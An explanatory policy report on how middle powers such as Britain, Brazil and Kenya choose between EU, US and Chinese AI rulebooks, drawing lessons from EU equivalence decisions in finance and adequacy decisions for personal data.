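# How middle powers choose between rival AI regulatory blocs

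## The rival rulebooks, the states in between and the ways to align

A handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Hospitals, banks and ministries in Britain, Brazil, Japan and Kenya use models from abroad, and local firms build products on those models to sell abroad under other countries' rules. The governments of these countries have to decide whose AI rules to follow, and how closely. States outside a large market have long faced a similar choice in banking, personal data and manufactured goods, weighing the benefit of matching the market's rules against the loss of control. In AI, the European Union, the United States and China set the terms, and each forms a regulatory bloc with the states that follow its rules or join its arrangements.

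Much of the argument concerns general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

### Who counts as a middle power

Writers on AI policy call the states in between "middle powers". The term comes from international relations, where scholars have never agreed on its meaning. Some rank states by military and material strength, others by regional influence or by conduct in international institutions. The AI policy analyst Anton Leicht uses it for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, argue that wealth is the wrong test. It leaves out Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding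 duties for model providers in their sample, and overlooks that Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. Under their definition, a middle power hosts no frontier developer, so it cannot regulate models where they are created, but its market, regional influence or own rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models there.

This definition is more useful for a study of alignment because it depends on what a government can do. It also needs a threshold. Schwab and colleagues take theirs from a Californian statute and ask whether any developer headquartered in the country had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations by 30 July 2026. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere both fall below that threshold on outside estimates, but one larger training run could move either country out of the group. The United Kingdom is hard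 to classify for a different reason, because Google DeepMind trains frontier models and has its head office in London, but the American company Alphabet owns it. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, places the United Kingdom among the middle powers with Canada, Japan and Singapore and acknowledges that the group is mixed.

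The EU has no frontier developer either, and Schwab and colleagues count it among their twenty jurisdictions. Unlike the other nineteen, it has a binding law for model developers that foreign legislators study and sometimes copy, which makes it the centre of a bloc.

Governments regulate AI models they neither build nor license because those models can still cause harm in their countries. Whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on training data and safety tuning, which the developer settles at home, but the images can appear wherever people can use the model. Governments in this position mostly regulate the parties they can reach, such as the bank, online platform or public body that buys a system. A working paper by Schwab and colleagues examines provisions on risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in twenty jurisdictions. Sixteen have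 provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 percent of all the provisions are in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated. The paper counts texts, so its figures don't show how well the provisions are enforced. Leicht concludes that middle powers in this position should stick to governing deployment, because attempts to constrain frontier developers from outside have marginal effect at best. Schwab and colleagues are more hopeful about what a state can fix alone, though by their own count few have tried to bind a developer.

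### The three blocs in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024 and is the broadest of the three rulebooks. Article 2 covers anyone who puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, as well as foreign providers and deployers whose system's output is used in the EU. A Canadian firm that uses AI to rank job applicants for a German employer therefore falls under the Act even if it has no office in Europe. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, counts this direct reach as one of several ways EU rules spread, along with treaty negotiations and the training of foreign regulators.

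The Act bans a short list of practices outright and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, for instance in hiring, credit scoring or border control, or because it performs a safety function in a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device. Providers of these systems must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. Before sale, the system must also pass a conformity assessment, in which the maker or an outside body checks that it meets the legal requirements. Developers of general-purpose models must keep documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" have further safety duties. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose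 models, and national authorities enforce most of the rest. Fines run up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3 percent for most other breaches, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

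| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original list of banned practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining provisions, including fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use |
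| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards were late and many member states had not set up the authorities to enforce them. A state that had copied both the duties and the original dates would now be enforcing obligations on its own firms that the EU does not yet enforce on anyone. A gap that opens when one side changes its rules and the other does not is called passive divergence.

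The United States has no general federal AI law. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to discourage state AI laws, and told White House advisers to work with Congress on a federal framework that would override state laws (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Congress has not passed one. A draft from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would suspend state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has fought every federal attempt at override since the December order (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027 (The Paypers, *New York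 RAISE Act*, November 2026). All three laws cover large frontier developers and focus on openness about safety. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). These laws matter to foreign governments because they bind the companies whose models the rest of the world uses, and because anybody can read the safety frameworks that developers publish.

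The federal government exerts control in other ways. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government sees frontier models before release. According to a commentary in Just Security, the order creates no mandatory licence, and the president could not lawfully have created one without a statute. The administration finished the framework in August and has kept it secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, calls the framework voluntary in name only.

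The critics have a strong piece of evidence. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's most capable model (Brennan Center, 2026). Access returned on 1 July. The ban was based on users' nationality, so it made no difference how closely a country's AI law resembled the American approach. Export controls also cover computing power. On 15 November, the department announced a rule on remote access to advanced American chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule is meant to stop customers from evading chip export limits by renting the chips in data centres in third countries. American rules therefore apply within any middle power that hosts such a data centre.

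China regulates AI through binding national rules on particular uses, not a single statute. Ministries issue these rules jointly and extend them step by step. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, govern services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers are responsible for the content their systems produce and must train on lawfully obtained data. Providers of services that could sway public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. Since September 2025, providers must label AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's metadata. These rules largely do not apply abroad, so an Indonesian firm that downloads a Chinese model and runs it for Indonesian customers falls outside them.

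Beijing offers other countries cooperation on AI. In the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, Xiaotong Sun writes that China prefers to work through the United Nations, where it has a "Group of Friends" on building AI capacity, and that it offers developing countries technical help under the label of the Digital Silk Road. In July 2026 China also founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai. In a May 2026 report, CERRE argues that American federal policy has been moving towards the Chinese model, since Washington now wants influence over the whole industry in order to win the AI race. The ban on foreign users that followed in June fits that argument rather well.

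### The ways to align

Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, define regulatory interoperability as "intentional overlap and consistency between rules". The phrase covers two quite different situations. Two states may have similar laws, or one state may have a legal duty to accept what the other has approved. A firm with goods at the border cares a great deal which it is. The main ways to align are these:

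- Voluntary alignment means copying another's rules by one's own choice, with no treaty and no guaranteed access in return. The copying state decides alone and can stop when it likes.
- An equivalence decision is a bloc's unilateral finding that a foreign state's financial rules achieve the same results as its own, which eases access for that state's firms. The bloc decides, and the bloc can withdraw it.
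- An adequacy decision is the European Commission's finding that a foreign state protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. The Commission decides and can repeal it, and the EU's Court of Justice can strike it down.
- A mutual recognition agreement is a treaty under which each side accepts product tests and certificates from the other's approved bodies. Both sides must consent, and either can terminate.
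- Dynamic alignment is a binding promise to keep domestic law in step with another's law as that law changes. Both sides agree to the promise and either can leave the treaty, but only one of them writes the changes.
- A trade deal can include promises about AI or digital rules in exchange for lower tariffs or other benefits. Governments negotiate it together, and either can walk away, though the smaller economy usually has more to lose.
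- Coalition membership means joining an arrangement that a large power leads, such as WAICO or the American-led Pax Silica, which deals with supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. The leading power has the most say over the terms, and a member can leave by its own decision.

### Copying the AI Act brings no automatic access

The AI Act contains no equivalence or adequacy procedure for foreign AI laws, although the words "equivalent" and "adequate" both occur in its text.

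The July 2026 amendment added Article 2(13), which allows the Commission to limit some high-risk duties where other legislation gives "an equivalent or higher level of protection". That legislation must be EU product law listed in an annex to the Act, so a foreign statute cannot qualify. Article 2(4) exempts foreign public authorities that work with European police and courts, provided their country adequately safeguards people's rights, but it does not exempt companies. The European Commission's *Article 39* contains the closest provision to recognition, which lets certification bodies from a country that has an agreement with the EU carry out the Act's checks. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39* also includes the recital that favours mutual recognition of such results. The foreign bodies still test products against EU requirements, not their own country's AI law.

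None of the powers that the Act delegates to the Commission allows it to recognise a foreign AI law. The Commission may, among other things, revise the list of high-risk uses, update the documentation that developers must keep and change the thresholds for systemic risk. EU data protection law does give the Commission a power of recognition, which it uses to issue adequacy decisions. To create a similar power for AI, the European Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act, or the EU would have to conclude a treaty. Parliament and the Council rewrote large parts of the Act in July 2026 but did not add such a power.

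If a middle power copies the EU's AI Act word for word, a firm there that sells hiring software in France must still complete the EU's conformity assessment, appoint a representative inside the EU, register the system in the EU's database and answer to European authorities if something goes wrong. A firm from a country with no AI law must do the same. The first firm may find the work cheaper because it has already prepared much of the paperwork for its home regulator, but under current law copying the Act gives exporters no other advantage. A country also does not lose access to the EU market by declining to pass an AI law.

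The American side has nothing comparable either, because there is no federal AI law for a foreign one to match. Evidence on how recognition works once a state depends on it has to come from finance, personal data and product safety, where the EU has granted and withheld it for years. That evidence applies only by analogy, since a bank's capital or a toy's paint changes slowly compared with a frontier model, and regulators in those fields had decades to agree on what to measure.

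### Access, leverage and safety

A government choosing among these options trades off market access, leverage and safety. Exporters want market access so they can sell in the bloc without a second round of checks. Middle powers also need access as buyers of AI models and computing power. The June ban affected foreign users of a model, and the November chip rule concerns computing power. Leverage is the ability to hurt the other side by changing the arrangement or pulling out of it. Safety is the protection people actually get from harmful AI, which depends on what the rules say and whether competent people apply them.

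Market access, autonomy and safety often conflict. Dynamic alignment can give a smaller state deep market access, but it lets a foreign legislature write that state's future law. Voluntary copying keeps the state free to set its own rules but does not improve its exporters' access. Neither approach automatically brings safety. Almada points out that many countries may lack the technical and legal expertise to apply the AI Act's provisions on high-risk systems and general-purpose models, so even a faithful copy could go unenforced. A state might also decide that lighter rules will attract investment and accept some risk to its own public.

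The United Kingdom has tried to make AI safer without a statute. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, relies on access that developers grant voluntarily. Developers can reduce that access for reasons unrelated to Britain. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), written after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, the law firm WilmerHale urges clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, since they will have to reconcile them with what they tell Congress and the states. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists several unknowns about the secret American framework, including whether it stops developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, the institute could lose access to models it now tests, regardless of British law.

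## Equivalence decisions in financial services

Until 31 December 2020, a bank or broker authorised in Britain could serve customers anywhere in the EU from its London office. This right, known as passporting, came with the single market. Firms from outside Europe also used it by basing their EU business in London. The trade agreement that Britain and the EU concluded on Christmas Eve 2020 had only minimal provisions on finance. British firms that want to sell into the EU from home now depend on equivalence decisions.

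An equivalence decision is much narrower than a passport was. It covers one activity under one law, and often it doesn't let foreign firms sell anything new. In 2019, for instance, the European Commission found Argentina's bank regulation equivalent, which allowed EU banks to hold less capital against their lending to Argentine banks but gave Argentine banks no new customers in Europe. The Commission's *Equivalence in the area of financial services* (2019), which sets out its policy, acknowledges that only a few kinds of decision widen market access. Most of the benefit is that firms avoid having to follow two sets of rules at once.

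### How the Commission decides

The European Commission's power to declare a foreign regime equivalent comes from separate provisions in EU financial laws, each with its own criteria and effect. In 2019 the Commission counted around 40 such provisions in 17 laws, and by then it had used them to make over 280 decisions covering more than 30 countries. Where a law has no such provision, the Commission cannot recognise a foreign regime in that field, however good the regime is.

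A foreign government can ask the European Commission for an equivalence assessment, but the Commission does not have to begin one, and it first weighs what EU firms would gain. If it goes ahead, it usually takes technical advice from the EU's supervisory authorities for banking, insurance or securities markets. To be judged equivalent, the foreign rules must be legally binding, supervisors must enforce them effectively, and the rules must achieve the same results as the EU's, though their wording can differ. The Commission wants stronger assurances from "high-impact" countries, meaning those whose markets EU firms would use heavily, because a mistake about one of them could do more damage.

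The Commission calls equivalence "unilateral and discretionary" and may refuse a country that can show it passes all these tests. It also considers matters outside the financial rules, including sanctions, money laundering, tax and the EU's other foreign-policy priorities.

If the Commission decides in a country's favour, it can recognise the whole framework or only part of it, attach conditions and set an expiry date. It generally publishes a draft for 30 days of public comment. Afterwards it monitors the country and can amend, suspend or withdraw the decision on its own. It may allow a transition period but has no general duty to do so. Some activities require another step. For example, an equivalence decision on British clearing rules only permits the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, to recognise particular British clearing houses.

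### Twenty-one decisions against two

In the finance chapter of *UK-EU alignment and divergence* (2026), by Barnard, Dayan and colleagues, Sarah Hall counts 21 British equivalence decisions in favour of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). The EU has granted Britain two. It has granted far more to the United States and Singapore, although their rules are much further from the EU's than Britain's are.

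Similarity of rules cannot explain these numbers, because British financial law was still largely EU law when passporting ended. Parliament had preserved it to avoid disrupting markets. Hall's explanation is that the EU wants "strategic autonomy" in finance, which means building up its own capital markets and relying less on a large financial centre it no longer regulates.

Officials in Brussels also justified the refusal at the time by saying that they needed to know how far Britain intended to diverge, as Huw Jones of Reuters reported in *Amsterdam displaces London as Europe's top stocks centre after Brexit* (2021). Boris Johnson's spokesman replied that London had already supplied the paperwork. The Commission's concern was reasonable. A finding of equivalence is only useful while it stays true, and Britain has since delayed new global bank-capital rules and proposed to stop publishing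 the names of firms with large short positions. But the refusal also weakened Britain's reasons for keeping its rules close to the EU's, because a government loses little by diverging if the other side has given it almost no access to withdraw.

Britain has meanwhile become more generous with equivalence. It carried around 270 of the EU's equivalence decisions about other countries into its own law. In July 2026 it found the clearing rules of seven more jurisdictions equivalent, including Japan, India, Australia and part of the American system, with no expiry date, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Central Counterparties (Equivalence) Regulations 2026* (2026). The Treasury has also loosened the test, so ministers can now give favourable treatment to a foreign jurisdiction without finding its law equivalent, provided that this fits regulatory objectives such as British competitiveness,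 according to Clifford Chance's *From equivalence to recognition* (2025). None of this has persuaded the Commission to reciprocate. Britain's decisions help British firms that want to use foreign markets, but Britain granted most of them at the outset and so gave up whatever it might have obtained in return.

### Share trading left London and clearing stayed

EU law requires investment firms to trade most EU-listed shares either on an EU platform or on a foreign one that the Commission has recognised. The Commission did not recognise London's platforms, and on 4 January 2021, the first trading day after the Brexit transition, more than €6 billion of daily trading moved from London to platforms inside the EU, much of it to Amsterdam. The figures below are daily averages from The Irish Times' *London reclaims top share trading spot from Amsterdam* (for the end of 2020 and June 2021) and City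 AM's *London continues to roar back as City overtakes Amsterdam* (2024) (for 2024).

| Period | London | Amsterdam | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, whole year | €17.5 billion | €2.6 billion | Jones |
| December 2020 | €14.3 billion | €2.2 billion | The Irish Times |
| January 2021 | €8.6 billion | €9.2 billion | Jones |
| June 2021 | €8.92 billion | €8.8 billion | The Irish Times |
| May 2024 | €9.3 billion | €8.9 billion | City AM |

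London has regained first place at times, but with about half the trading it had in 2020. The business moved quickly because Cboe and the London Stock Exchange's Turquoise, which ran large share-trading platforms in London, had begun setting up in Amsterdam after the 2016 referendum. Some of the trading therefore stayed with the same companies but moved under EU supervision.

The EU captured only part of the trading that London lost. In euro interest-rate swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange fixed for floating interest payments, London's share of trading fell from just under 40 percent in July 2020 to just over 10 percent in January 2021. The share traded on platforms in Amsterdam and Paris rose from 10 percent to a quarter, and the share on American platforms doubled to 20 percent. EU firms could trade in New York because the Commission had recognised American platforms, so some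 business moved further from EU supervision than when it was in London. London remains Europe's leading international financial centre and, by Hall's figures, handles 38 percent of the world's foreign-exchange trading. A smaller centre might have found the loss harder to absorb.

The EU did grant equivalence to British clearing houses. A clearing house, or central counterparty, stands between the two sides of a trade, collects collateral from both and covers the loss if one of them fails. Its failure, or a sudden cut in access to it, could spread losses through the banking system. A single British house clears more than 90 percent of all cleared euro interest-rate derivatives, according to *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/215* (2025). EU banks could move a share trade to Amsterdam overnight, but not this stock of outstanding contracts.

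The Commission has recognised Britain's clearing rules three times in a row. A decision of September 2020 ran to 30 June 2022, one of February 2022 ran to 30 June 2025, and one of January 2025 runs to 30 June 2028. In the 2025 decision, the Commission says it made the original grant to avoid an "abrupt disruption". In 2021 it set up a working group to study how to move the contracts into the EU, and the group's discussions showed that June 2022 was too soon to move them.

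Similar rules were necessary for these decisions, and the Commission found that Britain met the conditions largely because it had copied the EU's clearing law. The Commission had doubts about one of the three conditions because Britain had suspended some EU amendments on recognising foreign clearing houses and given the Bank of England wide discretion to withdraw temporary recognition, which the Commission thought created legal uncertainty. It nevertheless treated the condition as met "at this point in time". It overlooked this flaw in clearing, where EU banks needed London, but would not recognise British share-trading platforms, even though their rules were also inherited from the EU.

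The terms are still strict, and they give the EU a view of British supervision. The decision covers only clearing houses that Britain had already authorised on 31 December 2020, so it excludes new ones. ESMA must have immediate and continuing access to information on the houses' collateral, stress tests and default funds. British authorities are expected to report every change to the relevant rules, and the Commission can revoke the decision at any time.

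The EU is also using the time to make itself less dependent. EMIR 3, a 2024 law amending the European Market Infrastructure Regulation, requires some EU firms to hold "active accounts" at clearing houses inside the EU. Since 24 June 2025 they have had to put a certain number of trades through those accounts. The Commission chose 2028 as the expiry date to leave time for the law to take effect and for officials to measure the result. ESMA had until 25 June 2026 to assess whether the law was reducing the risk, and the Commission then has six months to write its own report.

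PostTrade 360 (2025) reported that the financial industry had asked for no time limit, while the European Parliament's economic committee feared that another extension would discourage firms from moving. Maria Luís Albuquerque, the commissioner for financial services, defended the extension as protecting financial stability, but also said that the EU would keep reducing its "over-reliance" on British clearing houses. Britain has real leverage here, but EMIR 3 is meant to remove it. If the law works, the next negotiation will be harder for London even if British rules stay the same.

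### Swiss exchanges and the framework treaty

Switzerland shows what can happen to a state that passes every technical test but has less bargaining power. Its exchanges needed EU recognition because of the same share-trading obligation that later affected London. Firms from the European Economic Area, which includes the EU, made up almost 60 percent of foreign participants on the main Swiss exchange, according to CapLaw (2025), a Swiss legal journal.

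In *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2441* (2017), the European Commission assessed Swiss exchanges against four conditions: proper authorisation and supervision, clear rules for admitting shares to trading, adequate information for investors, and safeguards against market abuse. It recognised them for only one year. The Swiss foreign-policy think tank foraus noted in *Last-Minute Christmas Gift With a Catch* that a draft leaked the month before had no time limit and no link to politics.

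A year later, the Commission again found that Switzerland met all four conditions, but this time it extended recognition by only six months, to 30 June 2019. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/2047* (2018) explicitly ties that date to progress on a framework treaty, which was to set common institutional rules for the agreements through which Switzerland takes part in the single market. Negotiators had agreed a full draft, but the Swiss government had opened a domestic consultation instead of signing it. The Commission let recognition lapse on schedule, without having to find any fault with Swiss exchanges.

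The Swiss government had prepared a countermeasure in an ordinance of November 2018, which requires foreign exchanges to get Swiss permission to trade the shares of Swiss companies. From 1 July 2019, the finance ministry barred exchanges in the EU from trading these shares (Federal Department of Finance, *FDF activates protective measure to protect stock exchange infrastructure*, 2019). Once the shares could no longer trade on EU platforms, the EU's trading obligation stopped applying to them, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff explains. EU firms could then buy them in Zurich as before.

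The defence succeeded, but Swiss companies could no longer have a second listing in the EU, and bidders in cross-border takeovers could no longer offer Swiss-listed shares without a cash alternative. Switzerland lifted the ban only on 1 May 2025, after the EU had changed the underlying law, and is still seeking equivalence, according to the Swiss State Secretariat for International Finance's *Measure to protect Swiss stock exchange infrastructure* (2025). The EU's pressure did not produce the treaty. The Swiss government broke off the talks in May 2021, and Swiss makers of medical devices then also lost their easy access to the EU market.

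Britain gained from the dispute. London lost its trade in Swiss shares in 2019 because Britain was then in the EU. In February 2021, now able to decide for itself, Britain recognised Swiss exchanges, Switzerland lifted its ban for British exchanges, and trading resumed. The Trade's *Swiss stocks propel London back to top spot following Brexit decline* attributes London's brief return to first place in June to that trade. Two states outside the bloc can settle such matters fairly quickly when neither has tied the decision to another dispute.

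### Five withdrawals over credit ratings

The Commission has also withdrawn recognition because the EU's own rules changed. Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and EU law limits how banks and insurers may use foreign agencies' ratings for regulatory purposes. The EU tightened its law on these agencies in 2013. On 29 July 2019 the Commission repealed its equivalence decisions for Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore, the first time it had withdrawn such decisions in financial services. It renewed those for Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico and the United States.

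None of the five had weakened its rules. By the Commission's account, they could no longer meet the EU's standard after the 2013 amendment and chose not to change their laws because so little business was at stake. This is a clear case of passive divergence, and the governments had a choice about it, since the Commission had told them of its plans and invited them to respond. The formal steps were quick, however. The Commission opened the drafts for comment on 11 June, closed the comment period on 9 July and adopted the repeals less than three weeks later. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/1278* (2019), which dealt with Singapore, took effect on the twentieth day after its publication.

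The damage was limited because all five countries could still use another route in EU law, "endorsement", according to a footnote in White & Case's *EU/Rest of the World Equivalence Decisions* (2021). Under endorsement, an agency registered in the EU takes responsibility for ratings that an affiliated agency issues abroad. Losing equivalence therefore meant more work for some agencies but did not shut their ratings out. A government deciding how much to legislate, or how much freedom to give up, in exchange for recognition ought to find out first what its firms could do without recognition.

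### Financial stability and political pressure

The EU has a serious defence of its practice. When a foreign clearing house or exchange fails, EU banks and taxpayers may bear part of the loss, yet EU supervisors cannot give it orders. The Commission describes equivalence as mainly a way of managing that risk. On this view Britain should face closer scrutiny than Singapore, since far more EU money passes through London. *Third country equivalence in EU banking and financial regulation* (Deslandes, Dias and Magnus, 2019), written for the European Parliament, describes the tougher treatment of "high-impact" countries as a general trend in EU law at the time, not limited to Brexit.

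The supervisory argument is strongest for clearing, where the exposure is enormous and EU law now lets the authorities, as a last resort, require a foreign clearing house to serve EU firms from inside the EU. It is less convincing for swaps trading, because the Commission accepted trading in New York under American rules but refused it in London under rules copied from the EU's own. The wish to build a financial industry inside the EU explains that choice better, and Commission officials were fairly open about it.

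Swiss critics go further and accuse the Commission of using a technical finding to win an unrelated negotiation. The law firm Homburger, in *Stock Exchange Equivalence* (2018), wrote that the one-year limit was meant to exert pressure in other talks, and foraus called it a "political power play". The European Commission (2017), however, argued in a press release that every share in Switzerland's leading index also traded in the EU, so Swiss trading affected EU markets more than trading elsewhere did. It added that member states had already ruled out further access for Switzerland until a framework treaty was in place.

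The first half of that reply would justify close supervision of Swiss exchanges, but the Commission had just found their supervision satisfactory. Only the second half, which is political, explains the expiry date. Acting on a political reason was probably lawful, since the Commission's discretion extends to foreign policy. But a state that relies on equivalence has to consider its whole relationship with the EU, because good financial regulation alone won't protect it.

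### What would carry over to AI

If the EU ever gave the Commission a power to recognise foreign AI laws, that power would probably resemble its equivalence power in financial services, under which the Commission decides alone and can withdraw its decision. The EU amended its AI Act within two years of its entry into force, and a state with an equivalence decision would have to follow such changes or risk losing it. In the credit-rating case, five governments thought this was not worthwhile, even though the rules had changed only once in several years.

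The three tests would also be awkward for several middle powers. A country that relies on guidance and voluntary commitments would fail the requirement that rules be legally binding. Britain is in that position for most uses of AI, because it has asked existing regulators to apply broad principles. The test of results would be even harder to apply. Financial regulators can compare capital, collateral and losses under stress, but AI regulators have no comparable measure of how dangerous a model is, so the Commission would have more discretion.

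Other parts of the record are less applicable to AI. Without equivalence, London's platforms lost most of their EU share trading at once. If a country's AI law were not recognised, its companies would have to duplicate work but would keep their access to the market. Switzerland could defend itself because it controlled where Swiss shares traded, but a middle power has no similar control over AI models that foreign companies develop.

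The clearing case is the most discouraging comparison for middle powers. Britain obtained three decisions because EU banks could not do without clearing in London. In AI, the EU depends mostly on American models. If dependence also decided AI recognition, the United States would have the strongest claim, despite having no federal AI law to assess. A middle power could still offer the EU information, as the Bank of England does when it shares data on British clearing houses. But the Bank can compel clearing houses to provide that data. Britain's AI Security Institute has no such power over developers, so it could not promise the EU the continuing access that ESMA has.

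## Adequacy decisions for personal data

The EU broadly recognises British rules on personal data, though it refused to do so for most of finance. On 19 December 2025 the European Commission renewed its finding that British law protects personal data adequately, so EU hospitals and insurers, for example, can keep sending records to British partners without special paperwork. Britain kept this status partly by not making changes to its data law that ministers had planned since leaving the EU.

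EU law has restricted exports of personal data since 1995, because companies could otherwise escape European privacy rules by processing the data abroad. The restriction is now part of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which makes exceptions for necessary transfers, such as sending a guest's details to book a hotel. Companies can also use standard contractual clauses, ready-made terms that bind the foreign recipient to protect the data, but each company has to do that legal work itself. An adequacy decision makes this work unnecessary for transfers to an entire country.

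### What "adequate" means

The original law allowed free transfers to countries with an "adequate" level of protection but left the word fairly open. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that it meant protection "essentially equivalent" to that inside the EU, and the GDPR uses the same phrase. In *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2574* (2025), which renewed the British finding, the European Commission explains that a foreign country can protect data by different means from the EU's, as long as its legal system as a whole gives effective protection in practice.

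Besides data protection law, the Commission examines the rule of law, police and intelligence services' access to data, and whether people can enforce their rights in court. It also considers whether an independent authority supervises compliance and what international commitments the country has made.

The Commission has much less freedom to be generous on personal data than in finance. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects privacy and personal data, and the Commission cannot waive the Charter to please a trading partner. If it approves a country whose protection falls short, the Court of Justice can strike the decision down.

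The Court can strike down an adequacy decision, but a country with excellent data protection has no practical way to make the Commission start an assessment. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, complained in *Unlocking EU Global Digital Trade* (2023) that outsiders know very little about how the EU chooses which countries to assess or how it assesses them.

### From assessment to expiry

The Commission first studies the country's law and practice, usually in long talks with its government, and publishes a draft decision. It then asks for a non-binding opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities. Representatives of the member states vote on the draft in a committee, and the Commission adopts the final text. The British renewal took about five months from the draft of 22 July 2025 to adoption in December, even though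 the Commission already knew British law well.

After adopting an adequacy decision, the Commission must monitor the country and review the decision at least every four years. If protection seems to have weakened, it asks the foreign government to fix the problem within a set period of up to three months, which it can extend. It can then suspend, repeal or narrow the decision, and in urgent cases it can do so immediately. Adequacy decisions normally have no expiry date, and only Britain's has one (EDPB, *Opinion 26/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision*, 2025).

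National data protection authorities must accept an adequacy decision while it is in force. If an authority doubts that the decision is lawful, perhaps because one person has complained, national law must allow it to go to court, and the national court can refer the question to the Court of Justice. A single complaint can therefore lead the Court to invalidate an arrangement that thousands of companies use.

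### The American arrangements

Complaints by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, have twice led the EU's Court of Justice to strike down adequacy decisions for the United States. The Commission approved the first arrangement, Safe Harbor, in 2000. American companies could join it by promising to follow a set of privacy principles. After Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013, Schrems complained to the Irish data protection authority about Facebook's transfers, and the resulting case led the Court to strike down Safe Harbor in 2015. The Court struck down its replacement, Privacy Shield, in July 2020. According to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), the Court found in both cases that American surveillance failed to meet EU standards for privacy and redress.

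The EU's Court of Justice struck down both the Safe Harbour and Privacy Shield arrangements with the United States, even though the Commission had defended them and the United States was the EU's most important partner in digital trade. Middle powers can take some comfort from this, since the legal test applies to strong countries too. But a middle power could also lose its own adequacy decision under that test while its relations with Brussels are good.

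The third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from 2023. It is based on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2022, which limited surveillance and led to a new Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints from Europeans. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces companies' privacy promises. The framework covers only companies that sign up, which numbered more than 3,700 in November 2026.

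Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework and lost on 3 September 2025. His appeal to the Court of Justice is pending. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025) lists four grounds. He argues that the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not make them independent, and that the court is not a tribunal "established by law" because the executive created it. He also objects that American agencies can collect data in bulk without prior approval from an independent body, and that the president can secretly update the list of purposes for which they may do so.

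In November 2025, Nash (2025) described the framework in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* as politically fragile and vulnerable to shifts in Washington. The following June, the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss the FTC's commissioners at will. The European Commission's adequacy decision had relied on their independence and said that the president could remove them only for specific failings. In July, the Board's chair, Anu Talus (2026), asked the Commission in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* to assess closely whether the ruling affected the framework. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, Schrems's campaign group, noyb, counted 259 references to the FTC in the adequacy decision and called on the Commission to withdraw the decision in an orderly way.

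EU and US officials disagree with noyb. Duball (2026) reported in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that the American official in charge said the ruling had no practical effect on the FTC's power to police companies' promises. His counterpart at the European Commission added that it mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data, and left standard contractual clauses untouched. The lawyers Propp and Swire agree with the officials about the review court in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress*.

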